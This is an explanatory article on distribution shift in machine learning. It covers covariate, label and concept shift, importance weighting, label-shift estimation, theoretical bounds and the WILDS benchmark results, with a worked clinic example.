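# Distribution shift in machine learning: covariate, label and concept shift

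## What distribution shift is, and its three main kinds

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data people later apply it to. For example, a spam filter trained on one year's junk mail has to classify different junk mail the next year, or a hospital uses a diagnostic model developed at another hospital with different patients. The model can perform badly even if its developers measured its performance correctly, because they measured it on a different population.

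### The textbook assumption

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict a label y (such as a diagnosis) from an input x (such as medical test results) by training on examples that contain both. The standard assumption is that every example, during training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) points out that textbook methods assume that the training and test distributions are identical.

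A good deal hangs on this. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. The developers want a low expected loss on future cases:

R = Σ loss(x, y) · p_test(x, y), summed over all combinations of x and y.

As examples accumulate, the average loss of a fixed model approaches its expected loss under the distribution that produced those examples. The average estimates R, the expected loss in use, only if the model is used on that same distribution. Otherwise it approaches a different value, and more data from the same source make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. A held-out test set from the same source as the training set does not reveal this error.

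### Two factorisations, three kinds of shift

A joint distribution can change in endless ways. Researchers sort the changes by splitting it into two factors, which they can do in either order:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y) is how common each label is. The conditional p(y|x) is the chance of each label given the input, and p(x|y) is how common each input is within each class.

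*Covariate shift* is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays fixed ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Label shift*, or prior probability shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) need stay fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is, defines the three the same way, with both conditionals changing under concept shift. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example that fits concept shift in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. A language model trained before 2023 may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain rather than Inter Miami, because the right answer to the same question has since changed.

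A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. In one clinic's training data, 10% of patients have a disease. A blood marker is positive in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so 17% of all patients test positive (8% who are sick and 9% who are healthy), and 47% of those who test positive are sick. A second clinic then uses the model trained on this data, and 31% of its patients test positive. At least three different changes could explain the increase.

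In covariate shift, more people may carry the marker, but the chance of disease for a given marker result stays the same. In label shift, the disease may have spread to 30% of patients. In concept shift, the marker may now appear in 25.6% of healthy people, perhaps because a common medicine triggers it.

| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, of all patients | 17% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
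| Sick, of all patients | 10% | 16% | 30% | 10% |
| Positive, of the sick | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Positive, of the healthy | 10% | 20% | 10% | 25.6% |
| Sick, of the positives | 47% | 47% | 77% | 26% |
| Sick, of the negatives | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.9% |

The model estimates that a patient who tests positive has a 47% chance of disease. This estimate remains correct under covariate shift, but it is far too low under label shift and far too high under concept shift. If doctors treat anyone whose chance of disease exceeds one half, label shift changes the correct decision for every positive patient from not treating to treating. Doctors cannot identify the kind of shift from the share of positive tests alone, because it is the same in all three cases.

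In the table, label shift raises p(y|x) from 47% to 77%, although nothing about the disease or the marker has changed. Covariate shift likewise changes p(x|y). A change in one conditional therefore doesn't prove concept shift; one also has to check whether the other conditional stayed the same.

### Causes, effects and the shift to expect

Which kind of shift is plausible depends largely on what causes what. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) start from the principle that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how common each cause is. If one of the two changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. In their example, the basic machinery that splices genetic sequences may be much the same across species even though the sequences differ.

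When the inputs cause the label, the causal mechanism is p(y|x). A change in the distribution of inputs should not change this mechanism, so the result is covariate shift. In the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting the risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits (Storkey leaves passive smoking aside).

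In other problems the label causes the inputs. For example, the digit someone intends to write determines what the image looks like. The mechanism is then p(x|y), and a change in how often people write each digit causes label shift. According to *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), medical diagnosis is usually this kind of problem too, because diseases cause symptoms. At the clinic, a marker that the disease releases into the blood would suggest label shift, while an inherited variant that raises the risk of disease would suggest covariate shift.

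This is a guide to what is likely, and Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems. Their analysis assumes that x and y have no hidden common causes, and a mechanism can still change, as the marker's does in the concept-shift example. They also caution that even when p(y|x) is fixed, a model fitted to finite data may be a simple approximation that works only where training inputs were plentiful, so it may still need adapting when the input distribution changes.

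Many real models use both causes and effects of the label as inputs. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) treats the case in which only the distribution of the causes changes from one setting to another, while the mechanisms from causes to label and from label to effects stay the same. Covariate shift then holds for the full set of inputs. The kind of shift can therefore depend on which variables the developers chose to record. Suppose that the new clinic has more disease because its patients are older, and that age affects the marker only through the disease. A model given both age and marker is then under covariate shift, while a model given only the marker is under label shift.

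### From selection bias to dataset shift

Statisticians encountered the problem well before machine-learning researchers did, mostly as selection bias, where the sample differs from the population because of how people or things got into it. *learning when test and train inputs* (2007), a blog report from a workshop, describes an insurer that wants to predict claims from new applicants but has claims data only for people it has already insured.

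Storkey credits the economist James Heckman with the first solution, in 1974. Heckman's approach uses two linear models, one for the outcome and one for selection into the sample, with Gaussian noise terms that may be correlated. In the procedure that Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe, the analyst estimates the selection model, uses it to compute a correction term for each person (the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability, both at that person's selection score), and adds this term as a variable in the outcome regression. The procedure works poorly when the same variables predict both selection and outcome, because the correction term may then add little to what the regression already contains.

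Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The setting was again statistical, this time sample surveys and designed experiments, where the inputs that researchers observe follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Shimodaira weighted the observed examples so that they would represent that population.

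Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in earnest at a workshop in December 2006, part of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. In the announcement, *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues noted that many proofs of statistical consistency, the guarantee that a method approaches the right answer as data grow, rely on a single distribution. The announcement concentrated on covariate shift. The four organisers then edited the 2009 volume *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Moreno-Torres and colleagues identify its title as the first use of the general term "dataset shift".

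The volume covers more than the workshop did, but its main focus is also covariate shift. All five chapters in its part on algorithms deal with it. One of them, by Amir Globerson and colleagues, treats the shift as a game in which an opponent deletes the input features that a classifier needs most. In the more general chapters, David Corfield connects dataset shift to the old philosophical question of when past experience justifies a prediction about a new time or place, and Shai Ben-David analyses representations of the data in which training and test sets look alike.

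### Storkey's six categories

Storkey's chapter sorts shifts by the process that produces them, which gives six categories rather than the three kinds that come from the factorisations. Two of the six, simple covariate shift and prior probability shift, are the same as covariate shift and label shift.

Storkey calls it *sample selection bias* when a case's chance of entering the training set depends on its label. For example, a survey in a railway station is more likely to reach leisure travellers than commuters in a hurry. Moreno-Torres and colleagues instead treat selection as a cause of shift, and work out which kind it causes. Selection that depends on neither x nor y produces no shift. If it depends on x alone, it can produce covariate shift, as when a bank has repayment data only for applicants it approved based on their forms. If it depends on y alone, it can produce label shift, and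 if it depends on both, it can produce any of the three kinds.

*Imbalanced data* is a case of deliberate selection. Loan defaults are rare, so a developer who wants to study them discards many of the good loans to balance the classes. This causes label shift of a known size, which the developer can correct by rescaling the predicted probabilities. Storkey remarks that practitioners often skip this correction, and that the classifier may even seem better without it, since they usually care more about errors on the rare class.

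In *domain shift*, the way a quantity is measured changes. For example, inflation changes what a price means, and lighting changes the colours in a photograph. Storkey describes a hidden, stable quantity that determines the label, and an observed x that is a function of it. This function differs between training and use. If we look only at x, which is what the model receives, this is concept shift, because the same x can now correspond to a different hidden value and so to a different label.

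*Source component shift*, which Storkey suspects is the most common form, occurs when data come from several sources whose proportions change. For example, a shop might sell a product made by several factories, with the share from each changing with the supply chain. If nobody records the source, both p(y|x) and p(x|y) can change even though every factory works as before. But if the sources occupy separate regions of the input space, each input identifies its source, so p(y|x) stays the same and the only shift is covariate shift.

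This list has no separate entry for concept shift, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues noted. Domain shift and source component shift cover some cases of it, but neither fits very well when the mechanism itself changes, for example when a medicine starts to trigger the marker in healthy people.

### A confused vocabulary

Researchers have not named these shifts consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found distribution shift called "concept drift", "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points", among other names. The term "covariate shift" is even more confusing because papers define it in conflicting ways. Shimodaira's sentence introducing the term mentions only a difference in the distribution of x. Most later authors added the condition that p(y|x) stays fixed, but one paper defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), roughly the opposite. At the 2006 conference, Sugiyama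 and Storkey (2006), in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, used the term for any difference between training and test distributions, while Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, called the same situation sample selection bias.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed standard definitions that depend on causal direction. Under these definitions, covariate shift can occur only where the inputs cause the label, and prior probability shift only where the label causes the inputs. Many later authors kept the formulas but dropped the causal condition. Some terms are still ambiguous in current work. Yang and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(y|x), which, taken literally, includes label shift, and they treat "concept drift" as a synonym for concept shift. Other authors use "concept drift" for any change over time in the data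 that a running system receives.

### Shifts that mix the kinds

Both factors can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside as rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They had good reason to be pessimistic. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that the inputs can look identical in two places while their labels differ arbitrarily, in which case unlabelled data would show no change. Progress on mixed shifts has come from assumptions that are looser than pure covariate or label shift but still restrict how the data can change.

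The best-studied of these is factorizable joint shift, introduced by He, Yang and Wang (2022) in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*. It is defined by the importance weight, which is an example's probability in the test distribution divided by its probability in the training distribution. The weight depends only on x under covariate shift and only on y under label shift. Under factorizable joint shift, it is the product of a function of x and a function of y, u(x)·v(y). In their example, a model that predicts health from wealth is trained on data from a hospital, whose patients are sicker and richer than the public, so the sample is skewed in both wealth (x) and health (y).

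On synthetic data of this form, corrections that assumed pure covariate shift or pure label shift left the prediction loss on the general population at about 0.77, the same as with no correction. The paper's own method reached 0.63, close to the 0.60 of a model trained on the general population. But the data suited this method unusually well, because it assumes that u(x) takes only a few distinct values, and in the example u(x) takes two.

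In the clinic example, where the marker and the disease are both binary, a shift is factorizable exactly when it preserves the odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. This ratio is 36 in training and stays at 36 under both covariate shift and label shift, but it falls to about 12 under the concept shift. Building on an observation by Dong and colleagues, Tasche (2026) shows more generally in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

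Because of this extra freedom, unlabelled test data do not fully determine a factorizable shift without further assumptions, as Tasche had shown earlier in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022). At the new clinic, if the odds ratio stays at 36, a 31% rate of positive tests is compatible with any prevalence between 0 and 100%. At a prevalence of 20%, for instance, 57% of those who test positive would be sick, which is between the 47% under covariate shift and the 77% under label shift.

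*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proposes another restriction, called sparse joint shift. The label and a few input features may shift together, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and the shifted features. A clinic that records dozens of measurements might satisfy this if its patients differ from the training population in age and disease rates but have laboratory results typical for their age and condition.

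## What theory proves about correcting for a shift

The usual correction for covariate shift gives each training example a weight, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. It rests on a short piece of algebra. Multiplying and dividing each term of R, the expected loss in use, by p_train(x, y) gives

R = Σ loss(x, y) · [p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y)] · p_train(x, y).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, and the whole right-hand side is an expectation under the training distribution. Averaging weight times loss over the training examples therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) cancels from the ratio, which leaves w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x). Computing w(x) requires inputs from the new setting but no labels. At the second clinic, under covariate shift, each positive patient in the training data would count 31/17 ≈ 1.8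 times and each negative patient 69/83 ≈ 0.83 times.

The algebra works only if every input that occurs in use is also possible in training. Otherwise it divides by zero, and the losses in the two settings can be arbitrarily different, as Arthur Gretton and co-authors note in their chapter of the 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

### When weighting helps and when it hurts

An unbiased estimate of the loss does not guarantee a better model. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira proved two results for large samples, one in favor of weighting and one against it.

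If the model is misspecified, no member of the model family is right at every input, so the best member depends on which inputs matter. The best weight is then p_test(x)/p_train(x), because in general only these weights lead to the best member for the test inputs. If the model is correct, one member is right at every input, and both the weighted and the unweighted fit approach it as data grow. The unweighted fit is the better choice in this case because it has less random error.

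Kanamori and Shimodaira illustrate the misspecified case in the 2009 volume. The true relation is a curve, y = −x + x³ plus noise with standard deviation 0.3, and the model is a straight line. Training inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and test inputs from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average gradient of the curve, here the average of 3x² − 1. The average of x² is 0.5 in training and 0.09 in test, so the best line has slope +0.5 in training and −0.73 in test, and ordinary fitting to the training data gets the sign of the slope wrong. When Kanamori and Shimodaira fitted a weighted line to 100 training points, it was close to an ordinary line fitted to 100 points from the test distribution.

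Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. In this example, a training point at x = −0.28 has a weight of 3.6, while one at x = 1 has a weight of 0.01 and hardly counts. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, n/E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight in training. Here E[w²] is about 2.4, so 100 weighted points are equivalent to about 42 unweighted ones. If the training and test input distributions were swapped, a few extreme inputs would have such large weights that E[w²] would be infinite.

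Shimodaira's compromise raises each weight to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). The chosen λ minimizes an information criterion, a relative of the Akaike criterion that statisticians use to compare models. This criterion adds the fitted line's error on the training data, measured with full importance weights, to a penalty for sampling noise. As λ rises, the error falls and the penalty grows. On Kanamori and Shimodaira's 100 points, the sum was lowest at λ = 0.56. The table shows the effect of this choice, with slopes and errors calculated for unlimited data.

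| λ | Slope of the line | Mean squared error on test inputs | What 100 points are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | +0.50 | 0.293 | 100 |
| 0.56 | −0.59 | 0.096 | 58 |
| 1 (full weighting) | −0.73 | 0.094 | 42 |

Noise accounts for 0.090 of each error, so the partial weights remove almost all the avoidable error and save 16 points' worth of data.

Shimodaira's theorems describe large samples and compare only weighting schemes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits for correct models with a fixed set of parameters. It proves that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case error of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The error of maximum likelihood is proportional to Tr(I_test · I_train⁻¹)/n, where the two Fisher information matrices measure how precisely inputs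 from each setting would determine the parameters. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters.

If the true relation in the example were a line, which has two parameters, the trace would be about 2.4, compared with 2 without a shift, so the shift would increase the excess error only a little. The corresponding large-sample figure for the fully weighted fit is 4.2, so weighting would make the excess error about three-quarters larger.

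For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues proved that full weighting is the best possible method in certain worst cases, provided that the weights are bounded. They argue that the results for correct models matter more and more, because large modern models can represent almost any relation. But they also cite earlier work proving that unweighted fitting is suboptimal under some covariate shifts in kernel regression, a flexible method without a fixed number of parameters.

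Another way to reduce the variance is to compute the weights on something simpler than the raw input. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* considers representations that keep everything the input reveals about the label.<br>

This 2026 paper proves that, with enough data, weights computed on such a representation can give a lower expected test loss than weights computed on the raw inputs, even for a misspecified model. Weights computed on the raw inputs also vary with features unrelated to the label, and this variation only adds noise.

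### The dispute in the 2009 volume

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) contains conflicting views on how much this matters in practice. Storkey argued that a true conditional model needs no correction, because p(y|x) is the same whatever the distribution of x. On this view, a weighted line is a local model of the part of the curve where the test inputs lie. Its benefit is that a simple model takes less computation and doesn't have to fit regions that will never matter. A cubic model fitted to the same 100 points can represent the true relation and needs no weights. Storkey preferred Gaussian processes, flexible models whose prediction at one input does not change when unlabelled inputs appear elsewhere.

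Masashi Sugiyama replied that developers still have to choose the cubic model. Very flexible models have high variance, so developers compare several candidates by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data, fitting on the rest and measuring the error on the held-out part. Some candidates are bound to be misspecified, and under covariate shift their held-out error is a biased estimate of their error on the test distribution.

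Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that multiplying each held-out loss by its importance weight corrects cross-validation for covariate shift. If the weights are known and each round holds out one example, the average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any loss, model and training method. In a simulation, they fitted lines to a curve from 150 points and used cross-validation to choose λ. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with the weighted version and 0.069 with the best possible choice of λ. The simulation was a hard case for ordinary cross-validation because most test inputs lay at the edge of the training data.

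Gretton and co-authors reported more modest gains. With plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighting made little difference and did not always improve results. It helped more with deliberately simple models, which researchers often use when they want to interpret the model or have few examples with many features. In their experiments, weighting could raise such a classifier from near chance to almost the performance of one with the right complexity. Their method, kernel mean matching, looks for weights that make the average of the training points match the average of the test points in a space of many derived features, so it does not need to estimate the two input distributions.

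These positions conflict less than they seem to. Storkey's is about fitting the right model once it has been found, while Sugiyama's is about finding it, and Shimodaira's theorems support both. It remains unclear how often a model is close enough to being correct, and flexibility alone does not guarantee that it is. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that nonparametric models, which grow more complex as data accumulate, can be misspecified too.

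Shai Ben-David argued that the covariate shift assumption rules out almost nothing unless it is combined with a limit on how labels can depend on inputs, for example that a linear function approximates the labels well. In realistic problems, the same input almost never appears in both the training and the test sample, so any labels are consistent with a single unchanging p(y|x).

### Estimating a label shift

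Under label shift, the importance weight for class y is w(y) = p_test(y)/p_train(y). If the new class frequencies are known, a developer can multiply each predicted probability by the weight of its class and rescale the results to add up to one. Estimating those frequencies without labels is the hard part, and two methods are most commonly used to do it.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use a classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each answer for each true class. A fixed classifier's answer depends on the label only through x. If p(x|y) has not changed, its rate of each answer within each class has not changed either. At the second clinic, take the marker itself as the classifier and call the unknown prevalence q. Then

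0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31,

so q = 0.30. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, w = C⁻¹μ, where C is the confusion matrix from labelled training data and μ is how often the classifier gives each answer in the new setting. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used this estimator since 1966.

The method assumes that the shift is a pure label shift, that every class in the new setting also occurs in training, and that C is invertible. Lipton and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the estimate converges to the true value even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, although a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. In the clinic equation, the last step divides by 0.7, the difference between the rates of positive tests among the sick and the healthy. For a marker that is positive in 20% of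 the sick and 10% of the healthy, it would divide by 0.1, so the same sampling error would change the estimate by seven times as much.

Invertibility can fail in ordinary cases. If a model gives even positive patients a 47% chance of disease and reports only the more likely label, it labels everyone healthy, so its labels can't be used to estimate prevalence. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead in such cases.

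Saerens and colleagues proposed the other method in 2002. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), starting with the prevalence in the training data as its estimate and repeating two steps. It adjusts each patient's predicted probability to the current estimate of prevalence, then averages the adjusted probabilities to get the next estimate. At the clinic, the estimates go from 10% to 16%, 22%, 25% and 28%, and approach 30%, the same answer as before.

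EM depends on calibration, which means that of the patients in the training population to whom the model gives a 47% chance of disease, 47% should be sick. If the model gave positive patients 60% instead, EM would estimate a prevalence of 34%. The confusion-matrix estimate would stay at 30%, because it uses only who tested positive. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) explain that EM needs correct probabilities for every class, not just the most likely one. They also report that in earlier comparisons EM consistently beat the confusion-matrix methods once researchers had recalibrated the classifier. EM benefits from correct probabilities because they contain more information than the predicted classes alone.

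Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs less calibration. It first counts the classes among the confident predictions. It then goes through the uncertain ones from most to least confident, adjusts each using the running count, and adds its most likely class to the count. The method consistently outperformed EM on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, under simulated label shifts.

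EM is also harder to apply to a model that was not trained for the task, because there are no training class frequencies to start from. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that assigns probabilities to options the user defines. They used its average prediction on a development set in place of the training frequencies, then resampled five datasets to change the class frequencies. EM reduced the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where calibration was initially worst. On the other three, the effect was not statistically significant. Recalibrating on labelled data helped far more.

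### Which correction is the right one?

The estimate of 30% depends on the assumption of label shift. The same 31% of positive tests implies a prevalence of about 16% under covariate shift and 10% under the concept shift described earlier. The 16% is also EM's second estimate, which is the average of the model's uncorrected predictions. Applying the wrong correction can be worse than applying none. Under covariate shift, the label-shift correction would raise the probability of disease after a positive test from a correct 47% to 77% and lead doctors to treat many healthy people.

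Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of the new inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if further assumptions single out one possible p(y|x) in the new setting. In their example, the inputs of each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the new inputs are a different mixture of the same two curves. Both covariate shift and label shift fit these data exactly, but they imply different error rates for the classifier, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both cases.

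According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), more unlabelled data makes the estimate of p(x) more precise but cannot show which of the compatible labelling mechanisms produced the inputs. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. At the clinic, a 90% rate of positive tests would do so, because under label shift only 80% would test positive even if everyone were sick. But no rate of positive tests could rule out covariate shift.

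A few labels from the new clinic can be enough to tell which shift occurred. Of 30 patients who test positive there, doctors should find about 14 sick under covariate shift, 23 under label shift and 8 under the concept shift. Storkey expected such labels to be available in practice, and wrote in the 2009 volume that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would use corrected predictions without checking them in the new setting.

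### Zero training error, total test error

Even knowing that the shift is a covariate shift may not be enough to correct for it. Ben-David's chapter gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the label depends only on the hundredth decimal digit, for instance 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. All training inputs have an odd hundredth digit and all test inputs an even one. The rule from input to label never changes, so this is covariate shift. A model that always predicts 1 fits the training data perfectly but gets every test input wrong.

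Importance weighting fails here because no test input can occur in training, so every training example has a weight of zero. Adding a small share of uniformly drawn numbers to both settings would make the weights usable in principle, but estimating them would require discovering the pattern in the hundredth digit. Ben-David notes that no finite sample gives a reliable estimate of a distribution when nothing is known about it in advance.

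Ben-David also proved that the gap between a model's test error and its training error is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is half the distance between the two input distributions, counting only differences that models of the chosen type could detect. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate this distance if the model type is not too flexible. The second is the lowest total of training and test error that any single model of that type can achieve, and measuring it requires test labels.

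In the example, the models are thresholds, which predict one label below some cut-off and the other above it. No threshold can separate odd hundredth digits from even ones, so the distance is zero. But every threshold's training and test errors add up to 1, so the bound allows a gap of 1, and the actual gap is 1. A model may therefore work on one set of inputs and fail on another, even when no model of its kind can separate the two sets.

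Later bounds replaced this second quantity with a direct measure of concept shift, the average difference between the training and test labelling rules. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this measure can take arbitrary values when some inputs occur only in training or only in testing. For example, if a clinic's training data contain only adults, they do not define any chance of disease for children, so the question of whether p(y|x) has changed for children has no answer.

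Chen and Xia solve this by comparing neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. They pair training inputs with nearby test inputs using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another that requires the least total movement. An extra term in the minimisation makes the pairing unique. The amount of movement measures covariate shift, and the average difference in labels between paired inputs measures concept shift. For models and losses that change smoothly, the test error is at most the training error plus a multiple of each measure. Both measures can be estimated from samples, although the concept-shift measure requires labels from both the training and test data.

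The new definition also separates the two kinds of shift differently. In Ben-David's example, every training input has a test input very close to it with the opposite label. By Chen and Xia's measure, this is close to pure concept shift, even though the rule that produces the labels never changes.

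## What benchmark experiments show

Developers can use theory to correct a known kind of shift, but experiments are needed to find out how much real shifts reduce accuracy and whether the corrections work on large neural networks. Researchers run these experiments on benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed split into training and test data.

Many earlier benchmarks used artificial shifts, such as recolouring handwritten digits or training models on cartoons and testing them on photographs. Such tests isolate a single change, but the results do not always carry over to natural data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

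### Ten datasets with natural shifts

WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) contains ten datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and software, adapted from data that specialists in each field had already collected. Every example has a domain label, such as the hospital, camera or user it came from. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if its shift was realistic and caused a large drop in performance. The training data also had to cover several domains, so that a method had some chance of learning what stays the same between them.

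The benchmark treats the data as a mixture of domains,

p(x, y) = Σ q_d · p_d(x, y), summed over all domains d,

where q_d is the share of domain d. A shift changes these shares. In *domain generalisation*, the test domains are absent from training, as when a model learns from slides from some hospitals and then has to classify slides from another. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain occurs in training, but its share changes. Koh and colleagues score these models on the domain where they do worst, because the loss on any mixture of domains is at most the loss on the worst one. Four of the datasets combine both settings.

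Neither setting specifies whether p(x), p(y) or the relation between x and y changes, so both can involve any of the three kinds of shift. The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, is close to covariate shift. Hospitals stain their slides differently, but the same image should get the same label everywhere, and the two classes are equally common in training and test. In iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, a new camera brings a new background and a new mix of species, so p(x|y) and p(y) both change. CivilComments, a set of online comments, measures accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each demographic identity, which again changes inputs and labels together.

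Strong concept shift is harder to fit into this design. Koh and colleagues considered a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA, in which the same sequence can have different labels in different cell types. They left the dataset out partly because they could not train one model that worked for all the cell types, even when the training data included all of them.

### Measuring the gap fairly

The simplest way to measure how much a shift lowers a model's performance is to test the model on held-out data from the training distribution and on the new data. However, the gap between the two scores also includes any difference in difficulty between the datasets. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to detect even for a model trained on local images. A fair comparison therefore tests two models on the same new data, one trained with examples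 from the new distribution and one trained without them.

In FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, models learn to identify land use from images taken before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 or later. A model trained only on the older images had an accuracy of 32.3% in its worst region, 16.3 percentage points below a model that also trained on newer images, which reached 48.6%. Models trained on the older images scored about 57% in their worst region on held-out images from the same years, so comparing old and new test images would have given a gap of about 25 points. The 16.3-point gap is a fairer measure, but it may be slightly too small because the second model had to fit old and new images at once.

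This comparison needs many labelled examples from the test domains, and Koh and colleagues made it for only four datasets. The table gives their results for ordinary training (ERM) with networks that were standard around 2020.

| Dataset and task | What changes | Measure | Without shift | With shift | Same test data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
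| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy, % | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | Accuracy, % | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
| OGB-MolPCBA: properties of molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision, % | 34.4 | 27.2 | No |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photographs | Country | Accuracy, % | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy, % | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 | No |
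| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy, % | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Amazon: star ratings from reviews | User | Accuracy for 10th-percentile user, % | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 | No |
| Py150: code completion | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names, % | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

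The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% on Camelyon17 is less certain than it looks because the two figures come from different slides, the test set comes from a single hospital, and the second figure had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten training runs. When Koh and colleagues chose the model settings using data from the training hospitals instead of a separate validation hospital, the figures became 98.7% and 65.8%. On CivilComments, the 92.2% is an average over all comments and the 56.0% is for the worst group.

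In one dataset that Koh and colleagues rejected, the task was to predict whether a pedestrian whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Models trained specifically on those groups did no better, so Koh and colleagues concluded that the gap came from noisier data for these groups, possibly caused by biased policing, rather than from a distribution shift.

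Koh and colleagues also found real-world shifts that had little effect on performance. In a dataset of driving scenes, changes of weather, time and location did not substantially reduce a model's ability to recognise which kinds of object were present. Several shifts between product categories, users and years in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest drops in performance. Koh and colleagues chose the ten WILDS datasets because their shifts caused large drops, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how common harmful shifts are.

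### CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

Koh and colleagues also tested three methods that use the domain labels during training. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means or covariances of a network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss on the domain where it is currently highest.

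Outside CivilComments, these methods beat ERM only once, when CORAL scored 32.8 on iWildCam and ERM scored 31.0. Some of their other scores were far below ERM's. On RxRx1, for example, IRM reached 8.2% and ERM 29.9%.

On CivilComments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to the way they sampled the data, which gave small groups more weight. The difference from the other datasets makes sense because a rare group in the training data contains useful examples that ERM gives little weight, whereas reweighting the training hospitals cannot add slides with an unfamiliar stain.

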